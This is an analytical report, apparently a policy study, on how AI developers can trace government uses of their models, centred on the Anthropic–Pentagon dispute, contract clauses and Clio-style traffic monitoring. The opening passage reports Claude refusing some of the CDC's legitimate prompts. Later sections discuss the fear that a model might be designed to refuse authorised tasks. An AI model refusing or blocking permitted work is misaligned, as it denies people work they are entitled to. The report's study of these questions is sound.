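A developer can learn a good deal about a use from the people involved in it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic became aware of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. This was a civilian use with an intermediary, and to fix the problem, someone must have told Anthropic roughly what the CDC was trying to do. People notice a refusal because it stops their work, but a summary that omits a relevant letter looks finished, so nobody would call the developer about it.

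Developers also learn about planned uses when customers ask for permission. Albergotti reports that Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. A contractor that thinks the usage policy already allows its task, or hasn't read the policy, has no reason to ask. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which would have made such requests routine.

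Sales relationships are a third source of information. When the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, one of the company's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic described this in its lawsuit, so by then it knew which agency the partner was serving. But only some of its customers' products contain Claude. Others are ordinary software that engineers wrote with Claude's help, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* explains, and in those cases the model may never process the agency's data.

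Developers can read the inventories like anyone else. A company that supplies models to Palantir could look at the DHS entry for ICE's tip tool, see that it lists "commercially available" models, and ask Palantir whether one of them is its own. Palantir could answer yes or no without sharing any tips. But the company might not get an answer, as the best-documented case shows.

### The Maduro raid

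The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 killed scores of his guards and Venezuelan service members. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through Palantir since November 2024. On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal reported that Claude had been used in the raid through Palantir. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately verify it.

Later reports differ on what Claude did. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, two sources said the military used Claude during the active operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role or whether the military used it through Palantir. A Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon* (2026), cites a person with knowledge of the assault who said the military had used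 Palantir's technology and Claude to prepare for it. Albergotti thought Claude's part was negligible. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

The accounts of what Anthropic did next matter more for judging what it knew. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official says an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official thought the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot. Michael later gave much the same account on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), adding that the episode made Pentagon leaders realise how dependent they were on one supplier. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarises the Journal's version, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the model had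 been deployed. Albergotti says the exchange took place during one of the two companies' regular check-ins.

Anthropic denied it, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, nor with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That wording does not rule out a routine technical discussion that touched on the raid. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February that the company had raised no concerns and had not brought up the subject beyond standard operating conversations.

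| Version of the exchange | Who gives it | What Anthropic would have known |
|---|---|---|
| An executive asked whether the military had used Claude | A senior official, speaking to Axios; Michael | Too little to be sure that Claude was involved, even after the raid |
| An employee asked how the military had deployed Claude | The Wall Street Journal's sources | That Claude was involved, or it assumed so, but not what Claude did |
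| The raid came up at a regular check-in, and a Palantir executive sensed disapproval | Sources speaking to Albergotti | Unclear without the exact words |
| Only routine technical talks took place | Anthropic | Unclear; the denial fits either knowledge or ignorance |

The first two versions both suggest that Anthropic had no logs to consult, because a company that could read the Pentagon's prompts, or even the names of the applications sending them, would have had little reason to ask Palantir. The accusation against Anthropic, if true, is therefore some of the better evidence that it could see little of the Pentagon's use.

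Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes one source who doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use. A separate source said Anthropic did have visibility and was confident that users followed its policies. If the second source meant that Anthropic could see prompts, it would probably have known what Claude did in the raid, and the question to Palantir would be hard to explain.

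Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by April Anthropic was telling a federal appeals court that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its model. Its incentives had changed since February, when it benefited from suggesting that its limits meant something in practice. In court it needed to show that it couldn't sabotage a military system, and having less access helped its case. The two positions are compatible if "visibility" in February meant talking to partners and relying on their assurances. The August order supports that reading, since it finds that Anthropic has no "direct visibility" into the Pentagon's use. On whether Anthropic could read prompts, the court record deserves more weight than an anonymous source, because lawyers who wanted to prove that it could didn't dispute the record on this point.

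The court also looked at what is almost certainly the same question to Palantir. Its order refers to an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon's operations. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, had moral or legal concerns, or meant something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. Both sides accept that before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in that situation. Amodei could have said this knowing very little about what Claude had done.

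Commentary has made the record less clear. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic said its talk with Palantir was about usage policy questions. In the statement Axios printed, Anthropic was describing its conversations with the Pentagon. The difference matters because a developer that asks an intermediary about policy is checking up on a customer, while one discussing technical matters may not be.

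Several facts that would settle most of this are missing. Nobody has published the wording of the exchange or Palantir's reply. Claude's task in the operation is also unknown, and it is unclear whether Palantir kept logs of Claude's use or could lawfully have shown them to Anthropic. The Pentagon probably has most of the answers.

### What developers publish

Developers publish little that would help someone trace a government use. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that national security agencies use Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) That is more than most companies volunteer, but it lists only broad activities, with no agencies, products or dates. OpenAI's figure of a million government employees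 with access to ChatGPT does not show what they use it for. Anthropic disclosed more about how Claude reaches the government in court filings, which it made because it was suing, than in its public statement.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers have published since 2023, is the main attempt to compare what developers disclose. The latest edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers rewrote some indicators, made several harder to satisfy and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. The average also covers everything from training data to risk assessment, so it is a poor measure of openness about downstream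 use.

In its downstream indicators, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asks developers for the split between consumer and business use, the five enterprises that use the model most, statistics by geography, and a representative, anonymised dataset that sorts queries into categories. The first two cover only distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data". This limit is sensible because developers can't disclose data they don't have, but it means a developer could answer fully and still leave out any use through a cloud host.

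If a developer did well on all of these, a reader might learn that a tenth of queries on its own service involve summarising documents and that its five largest customers are banks and software companies. Tallowfield is too small to make that list, and if it runs the model on a cloud host, the figures wouldn't include the benefits office's summaries. The index was built to assess companies, and it would need a question about government customers to be much help with federal decisions. Even with just a count of agencies by route, with the routes the developer can't see marked, an inventory reader would know where to stop looking.

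### Why the view is limited

Privacy is the most straightforward reason. A disability file may contain psychiatric notes, and the claimant gave it to a benefits agency, not an AI company. If the developer read the file to check that the agency was using the model responsibly, one more organisation would hold the claimant's medical history. Privacy is a strong argument against reading files but a weaker one against knowing that they exist, because a developer could know that Tallowfield sells a claims tool without seeing any claimant's evidence.

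Secrecy applies mainly to defence, intelligence and some police work. The Pentagon could hardly let a supplier's engineers read prompts about a raid in progress, but most civilian benefits work involves nothing comparable.

The better a developer can check on a government customer, the more it looks like a security risk to that customer. In his memo justifying the action against Anthropic, Michael warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with backdoors. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access. The warning would have been much more plausible if Anthropic had been able to read prompts or receive live alerts, which a company might want in order to enforce its own rules.

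Intermediaries also have commercial reasons to withhold details of government use from model developers. Palantir's customers are valuable to it, and Anthropic sells directly to federal agencies too. An integrator that reported every agency and application to its model supplier would be giving a possible competitor a list of sales leads. S&P Global notes that Microsoft has built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon while also selling its own models.

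Since February 2026, employees at any model developer have also had a political reason to hesitate before asking an intermediary what a government customer is doing. According to the senior official in the Washington Post story, a Palantir executive relayed a single question about one operation to the Pentagon, whose leaders then doubted whether they could rely on Anthropic. The NYU Stern center argues that punishing a company for setting limits teaches the industry that "responsibility is a liability". The dispute had other causes, chiefly the limits themselves, and is still in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a September ruling for the Pentagon in a parallel case and a request for rehearing.

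### Does not seeing a use excuse the developer?

A developer might say it isn't responsible for uses it had no way of knowing about, and for a single decision this is mostly right. If the model leaves a doctor's letter out of a summary on a cloud host's servers, nobody at the developer could have known or stepped in. The examiner could have opened the file, and the agency could have required the examiner to.

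Not having access to government prompts is a weaker excuse for missing patterns of error. A developer can test how often its model drops important documents from long medical files, using invented files or ones that patients have agreed to share. Suppose it finds a rate of 2%, and the benefits office runs 50,000 summaries a year. About 1,000 claimants would then have a summary with something important missing. The developer wouldn't know their names or even that the office exists, but it would know how often its model makes this error on similar files. It could publish the rate and warn intermediaries without seeing anybody's prompts.

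Albergotti's argument against developers' control over military use supports the same point, perhaps unintentionally. The maker of a fighter jet might tell the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force, but wouldn't demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. That comparison counts against a veto, but it also assumes that the maker has found the limit and told the customer. Amodei defended Anthropic's two restrictions to the Pentagon on similar grounds, saying they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail.

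It also matters why the developer can't see how the government uses its model. The developer has no way around a classified network, and it shouldn't try to get around a claimant's privacy. But when it signs a contract with an intermediary, it chooses whether to ask what kind of work the model will do and for what sort of customer. If it chose not to ask because the answer might be inconvenient, its ignorance is a poor excuse. It has a better excuse if it asked and the intermediary refused to answer, though it could then have declined the sale.

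Some people would put nearly all the responsibility on the government. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, told the Washington Post that companies worried about unlawful uses by this administration "should just not work with them". Both have a good case about who should decide, in benefits offices as much as in war, because an agency denies claims under powers from Congress that a software company doesn't have. But Kendall's advice also makes the supplier responsible for deciding whether to sell.

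Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) describes it as an open question whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. In the benefits case, it is hard to see why only one of them should be. The examiner signed without reading, the agency never tested the summaries, Tallowfield chose the model, and the developer may have known that the model drops documents. Each failed to do something they could have done, and the agency bears the most responsibility because it made the decision and could have checked the file.

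Developers can also make themselves responsible by assuring the public that their policies are being followed, and they can't then use their lack of visibility as an excuse. In February an Anthropic spokesperson said of its usage policies, "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance", and a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied in all cases. Six months later the court found that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and couldn't enforce the policy by technical means. The company's confidence may have been justified, but it must have rested largely on what partners and officials told it.

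## Usage policies and government contract terms

A developer can prohibit uses of its model that it can't see. Its usage policy binds the account holder, which is supposed to apply the same rules to its own customers. Government contract terms pass in the opposite direction, from the agency through the contractor towards the developer. In 2026 the two sets of rules came into open conflict.

### What the developers forbid

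The main documents are OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* and Meta's acceptable use policy for its open-weight Llama models. The table compares versions published between December 2024 and October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone checking a particular decision needs the version in force when the decision was made.

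| Developer and version | Decisions about people | Policing and surveillance | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review in listed areas, including essential government services, employment, migration and law enforcement | No real-time biometric identification in public for police; no predicting crime from personal traits alone; no profiling people without authorisation | National security and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval |
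| Anthropic, September 2025 | A qualified professional must review advice and decisions in areas such as law, insurance and employment, if the output goes to consumers | No parole or sentencing decisions, no predictive policing, no tracking someone's location without consent | Anthropic can tailor the limits in a contract |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that damage people's rights without human supervision, in areas such as employment, insurance and social welfare | No tracking or monitoring people without consent | Google may make exceptions where public benefit outweighs harm |
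| Meta (Llama 4), April 2025 | No unlawful discrimination in jobs, credit, housing or economic benefits; no general rule on human review | No gathering of sensitive personal information without a legal right to it | Meta has allowed US national security uses since November 2024, despite a general ban on military use |

All four policies would probably allow the benefits office's summaries. OpenAI and Google cover public benefits but require only that a person review or supervise the decision, and an examiner signs every denial. Anthropic has a stricter rule about who does the reviewing, but it covers output that goes to consumers, which probably excludes an examiner's internal summary. None of the companies specifies how much of the file the reviewer has to read. The personnel office's hiring memo is stricter than all four policies because its test is whether the official could have reached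 the same result from the documents alone.

The policies differ more on police and immigration work. ICE's ELITE tool extracts addresses to help officers find people. If it ran on Claude under Anthropic's standard policy, it would probably break the rule against tracking someone's location without consent. OpenAI would be more likely to treat it as law-enforcement work that needs human review, though its rule on profiling might also apply. ICE hasn't publicly named the developer, so the public can't tell whose rules apply.

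Exceptions make the public policies even less reliable, because developers usually grant exceptions in private contracts. Anthropic's terms for national security customers became public largely because of a court case involving the company. An official who reads the policy on a developer's website may be reading rules that another agency has already negotiated exceptions to.

### Who the rules bind

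OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make their direct customers responsible for what those customers' users do. In the benefits example, the developer's contract is with the fictional vendor Tallowfield Systems, which has to make sure the benefits office follows the policy, usually by putting similar rules in its own terms. If Tallowfield fails to do this, the developer can suspend its account but normally has no contract to enforce against the agency. The examiners might not learn of the rule until their summaries stop.

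Meta, by contrast, requires a company that ships a product containing Llama to pass on a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. The notice is useful for tracing because anyone can search a vendor's website for it. But it depends on the vendor's compliance, which Meta can't easily check because it doesn't run the model.

### The two purchasing memos

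OMB issued memo M-25-22, on buying AI, in April 2025 as a companion to M-25-21. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, traces two later GSA rules to it: a ban on training language models with government data and a preference for American AI. An agency can hardly follow the second rule without finding out who trained the model it is buying.

Memo M-26-04, of December 2025, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke" AI. It requires agencies to ask vendors of language models for several documents, which Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists:

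- an acceptable use policy that separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- model, system or data cards, with summaries of training, risks and benchmark scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to send feedback

Tallowfield could meet the request for cards by forwarding the developer's model card, and the agency would know which model it had. But OMB accepts "model, system, and/or data cards", so Tallowfield might instead send a system card for its own product that calls the model "a leading commercial language model". OMB also designed the list to expose political bias, and an agency would learn little about missing doctors' letters from a card full of benchmark scores. The documents go to the agency, not the public.

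OMB's request for a use policy shows that the administration expected vendors to set limits on use. A few months later, GSA drafted a contract clause that would have overridden many of those limits.

### GSA's clause

A clause in GSA's standard contracts can reach most agencies and many of their suppliers. On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required contractors to license their AI to the government for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the AI from refusing a task because of the contractor's or the developer's "discretionary policies", but would not have required anyone to retrain a model. It would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's usage policy.

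The March draft, which would have weakened developers' control over their models, also had the strongest tracing requirements of GSA's versions. Contractors would have had to disclose every AI system they used on a contract within 30 days of the award, and give 30 days' notice before a planned material change. GSA also wanted products to record "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", meaning which model handled a task and why. With that record, the benefits office could have looked up which model summarised a particular claimant's file on a given day in May.

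Companies objected to much of this, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June covering only language models that process government data. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA cut the licence back to the work defined in the contract or order. The contractor would have had to disclose all language models and the companies behind them within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract set a different date. At 50,000 summaries a year, the benefits office could have processed about 16,000 before its contracting officer learned which model wrote them.

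Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes four roles that GSA defined for companies in the chain from model to agency, each with its own flow-down terms. In the benefits example, the company that trained the model is the developer, the cloud host is the operator, and Tallowfield is both the integrator and the service provider. These role definitions were the closest GSA came to documenting the whole chain.

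Two exceptions would have let vendors withhold much of that information. The June draft exempted language models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and those "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase. GSA didn't define "incidental". If the benefits office bought Tallowfield's software to manage cases and the summaries came as an extra feature, Tallowfield could argue that it had nothing to disclose. GSA also added protection for trade secrets, which a vendor might use to avoid disclosing how it divides work among models.

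Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft still barred AI from refusing tasks on policy grounds. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, counted the ban on refusals among the provisions that GSA had left largely unchanged. So did Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*. In *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), the law firm Wiley thought GSA had removed it. The March draft had the ban in the licence grant in paragraph (d), but Ramsden and Loring found it in paragraph (b) of the June draft, so a reader who checked only the licence could easily have missed it.

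### The version now in force

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer before it issued the October deviation, the clause now in force. Contracting officers may choose to add it to older contracts.

The final clause covers more products than the June draft. Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it applies when a language model handles government data and is a "material feature" of what the government buys, including document and productivity tools. Tallowfield's software and Copilot should therefore be covered. The clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, so a developer can't override it with a click-through agreement.

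But GSA dropped the four roles. Flow-down terms now apply to subcontractors, defined as companies that handle government data in connection with the contract. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This rule is sensible for protecting claimants' files but less helpful for tracing models. If Tallowfield runs a model on a cloud host, the host handles the files and the developer never sees them, so the developer seems to fall outside the flow-down terms.

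Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days of a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output worse. The rule would cover a new model that Tallowfield knew was dropping more documents, but not clearly one it believed was better, and vendors usually replace models because they expect an improvement. Will doesn't say what happened to the duty to disclose models or the ban on refusals, so an agency should check its own contract before counting on either.

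Even under the two drafts, only the contracting officer would have learned which model was used. GSA never proposed to publish the names, and in the March draft it promised not to disclose contractors' confidential documents unless the law required it. A claimant would still have needed a records request or a lawsuit to find out. The agency could improve on this at almost no cost by having its contracting office send the model's name to whoever writes the inventory entry.

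The clause applies only to GSA's contracts, so an agency that buys through its own contract has to write its own terms. Older contracts, including those behind many cloud accounts, won't contain the clause until a contracting officer adds it.

The new definition of "government usage context" could also affect what developers publish. The term covers records that exist because the government used a model and that reveal how it works or support an inference about its non-public activities. If a developer noticed from Tallowfield's system prompts that its model was reading disability files, that knowledge might be protected information. A company would need legal advice before publishing a count of its uses in government.

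### The dispute with Anthropic

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presents the March draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Letson and colleagues date GSA's first circulated draft to January 2026, before the breakup, so the dispute can't be the clause's only origin. But the clause and the dispute both came from the same demand for "any lawful use".

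Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

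President Trump then ordered every agency, including civilian ones, to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. In a separate action on 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", a label meant for products that could compromise government systems. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, or by 2 September.

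Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal authorities to designate it a supply chain risk, and it got opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The judge found that the products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026,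 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The two findings about the technology are easier to reconcile than the two results. The California court found that Anthropic can't alter a model after delivering it, while Katsas was concerned with the model's design, which Anthropic controls before delivery. A company could in principle train the next version to avoid certain tasks, and the customer would have to catch this in testing. The Pentagon does test new versions, and what the majority feared is possible, but no one has observed it.

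On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. For now the Pentagon's exclusion stands, while GSA sells Claude to civilian agencies at a discount.

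### Looking for Claude

The removal order was an unplanned test of tracing. Agencies had a few months to find one developer's model, Claude, wherever it was, with whatever records they had. The difficulty depended on how Claude had come into use.

| How Claude reached the agency | How an agency could find it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff subscription | Check the list of accounts | Found within days |
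| Agency software on a cloud host | Search the code or logs for the model's name | Found, if someone searches every system |
| A contractor's product | Ask the contractor | Depends on the answer |
| Software that engineers wrote with Claude's help | Ask the engineers | Often impossible to establish, and the model may no longer be involved |

The Department of Health and Human Services fits this pattern, since its AI office could switch off staff accounts but had to rely on the department's divisions for the rest. Claude appears in the inventories only where someone chose to name it, so they would have given agencies a partial list at best.

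No agency appears to have published a list of the outside products in which it found Claude, so nobody can say how well the search went. Contractors had good reason to answer honestly, because they could lose the contract over a false answer. They could also switch models, as Anthropic's partner at the Food and Drug Administration did, and report that their product contained no Claude, which was easier than a long conversation about dependencies.

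Switching models satisfies the order but creates a problem for anyone affected by the product's output. Suppose Tallowfield's summaries had come from Claude and the company had moved them to another model over a weekend in March. The new model might leave out more letters or fewer. Any tests the agency had run would apply to the old model, and its inventory entry would not change. OMB's monitoring rule would help only if the use was high-impact and the agency knew about the switch. The order was meant to make government systems safer, but it may have caused untested model changes across federal software, and the records can't show whether it did.

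The search also shows why naming the developer matters even to officials with no interest in transparency. The Pentagon wanted Claude removed from its contractors' systems as well as its own, so it needed to know which developer's model each system used, which a claimant's lawyer would also want to know.

### Who decides which uses are acceptable

The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how to use lawful tools. This argument is persuasive for a benefits office. If a developer banned the use of its model in denying claims, a private company would be changing how a public programme runs, and claimants couldn't vote it out. A developer can also rewrite its policy at any time. An agency that has built its casework around a model would then have to follow rules it had no part in writing, or rebuild its software.

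Much depends on what counts as "lawful", though. Amodei pointed out in a public statement in February that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of someone's life. Congress wrote the relevant laws before anyone could do this cheaply. The executive branch's own lawyers decide what is lawful unless a court narrows the definition. Courts can do that only after someone sues, and people seldom sue over a tool they don't know about.

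Anthropic's case starts with a company's freedom not to sell. Declining a contract takes nothing from the government, which can buy from the several other developers that sell to the Pentagon. A supplier may also know better than its customer where the product fails. Neither point entitles the company to a contract, and there would be much less to argue about if the Pentagon had simply ended its contract with Anthropic and chosen another model. But it also labelled the company a security risk and barred contractors from using Claude in defence systems. Other suppliers will have noticed, and some will accept "any lawful use" to avoid the same treatment, even if they object to a particular use.

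The government has a stronger argument about timing. Withdrawing a tool that a customer already depends on is different from turning down a customer, particularly when the tool is built into a contractor's product and the agency never agreed to the developer's terms. The Pentagon's fear that it could lose Claude mid-operation was reasonable as a general worry, although Anthropic could not shut off a model it had delivered. The contract could settle most of this if the developer stated its limits before the agency signed, the intermediary passed them on in writing, and neither side could change them without notice. A government that disliked the limits could then buy something else before anyone depended on the product.

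Terms of that kind would matter in civilian agencies too. Anthropic's two limits don't concern disability claims, but a clause like GSA's March draft would also have overridden less well-known parts of a usage policy, including the requirement that a person review high-stakes decisions. The benefits office would then have been left with OMB's rule on human oversight, which applies only to uses that the agency labels high-impact, and the office had decided that its summaries were not high-impact.

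## How developers could detect or limit high-stakes uses

A rule on human review does little for a claimant unless someone notices when an office breaks it. A developer can look for high-stakes uses in its own traffic, in public records and in the behavior of other companies' products. It can then restrict the uses it finds, or it can set conditions before a sale. Each measure works for only some of the routes by which models reach agencies.

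### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic has described in detail how a developer can study its traffic without having staff read it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain a system that uses Claude to sort other people's conversations with Claude:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language and what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
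2. The system turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places descriptions with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring descriptions into clusters.
3. It drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
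6. The system arranges the clusters from broad to narrow so that staff can browse them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. When they checked 5,000 real conversations, no cluster that reached staff contained private information. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. Disability files would cost more because they are much longer.

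The third step would hide the benefits office. Tallowfield Systems, the invented contractor, has one account with the developer, so its 50,000 summaries a year would form a single-account cluster, which Clio would drop. Anthropic's published results also leave out business customers and all API users.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, also includes some traffic from its own API, and lets a small group of authorised staff link the results to accounts. These runs uncovered a network of accounts producing search-engine spam and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission. Tallowfield could show up in a run like this, unless it had a zero data retention agreement or reached the model through a cloud host.

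Developers could search for government casework using the method Anthropic used before the 2024 election. A model first picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters and looked more closely at a few. For casework, the model would instead pick out requests to summarise, rank or assess a named person's case for an official.

Even then, the developer would see the summary but not what the examiner did with it. Clio analyses only conversations, so it can't show whether the examiner also read the file. Tamkin and colleagues add that it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, and that not finding a use doesn't prove it is absent. Clio would probably miss one examiner who pastes a few files a week into a chatbot.

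Later work has focused on Clio's privacy protection. *Urania* (2025) calls that protection heuristic, because it depends on how well a language model follows instructions, and tries to replace it with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the chance of any particular result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

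A formal privacy guarantee could help or hinder the search for government uses, depending on whether it protects each conversation or each account. A vendor with 50,000 conversations could still stand out if the guarantee covered only individual conversations. If it covered each account, the results would have to look almost the same with or without Tallowfield, so they couldn't reveal the company.

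### Why most flags would be wrong

Most requests to a general-purpose model have nothing to do with anybody's benefits or immigration status, and this makes a request-by-request search inefficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 request in 10,000 feeds a high-stakes decision. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests:

| | Feeds a high-stakes decision | Does not | Total |
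|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. At two minutes each, staff would spend about 336 hours checking them, and they would read some of roughly 10,000 other people's requests.

The share of flags that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of requests that are high-stakes, t is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising t hardly helps, because even if the classifier caught all 100 cases, only 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that figure to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 ordinary requests.

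Real classifiers also make the same mistake repeatedly. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged people asking for help with their own résumés, perhaps because résumés contain a lot of personal information. A claimant asking a chatbot to summarise her medical records for an appeal would look a lot like an examiner asking it to summarise them for a denial.

### Judging whole accounts

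Flags become much more useful when the developer counts them by account. Suppose the developer has a million accounts that each send 200 requests a month. A hundred of these accounts belong to claims tools, and every request from those tools feeds a decision, so high-stakes requests are still 1 in 10,000. With the same classifier, an ordinary account would collect about 2 flags a month and a claims tool about 180. If staff looked only at accounts with more than 100 flags a month, they would find the claims tools and, as long as the classifier's errors were random, almost no other accounts.

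Some harmless accounts would also pass the threshold, because the classifier's errors aren't random. Suppose 200 accounts belong to law firms that summarise medical records for injured clients and set off the classifier nearly every time. Staff would then have 300 accounts to check, a third of them claims tools. That is a manageable number, and staff could settle most cases by phoning the customer, without reading any medical records.

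The system prompt is often a better clue than the requests. Tallowfield's software sends the same instructions with every file, so the developer could classify those instructions once instead of judging 50,000 summaries. The instructions also contain no claimant's data. Anthropic's safety staff did something similar when they used Clio to find a group of abusive accounts that all shared the same elaborate prompt. Volume can be supporting evidence, for example when an account sends very long documents and gets back one-page answers during federal office hours, but volume alone could also point to a law firm in Washington.

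Counting flagged requests by account works worst for integrators. If 2% of an integrator's requests fed decisions about people, its flag rate would be about 2.8% instead of 1%, and a company doing slightly unusual but harmless work could easily have the same rate. A developer could avoid this problem by grouping requests by system prompt or by giving each of the integrator's applications its own key. An agency's chatbot subscription poses a similar problem, because most of its traffic will be letters and meeting notes.

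A developer can run these checks only if it can process the traffic and its contract allows it to. If the model runs on a cloud host, only the host could run them, and if an agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, only the agency could.

### Checking public records against a customer list

Someone tracing a use from the agency's side can usually identify the vendor but not the model behind its product. A developer knows which vendors are its customers, so it could search the inventories for their names, then look up their federal contracts and job notices. A notice seeking an engineer to "tune prompts for a federal disability client," for example, would suggest that the vendor uses a language model in disability work.

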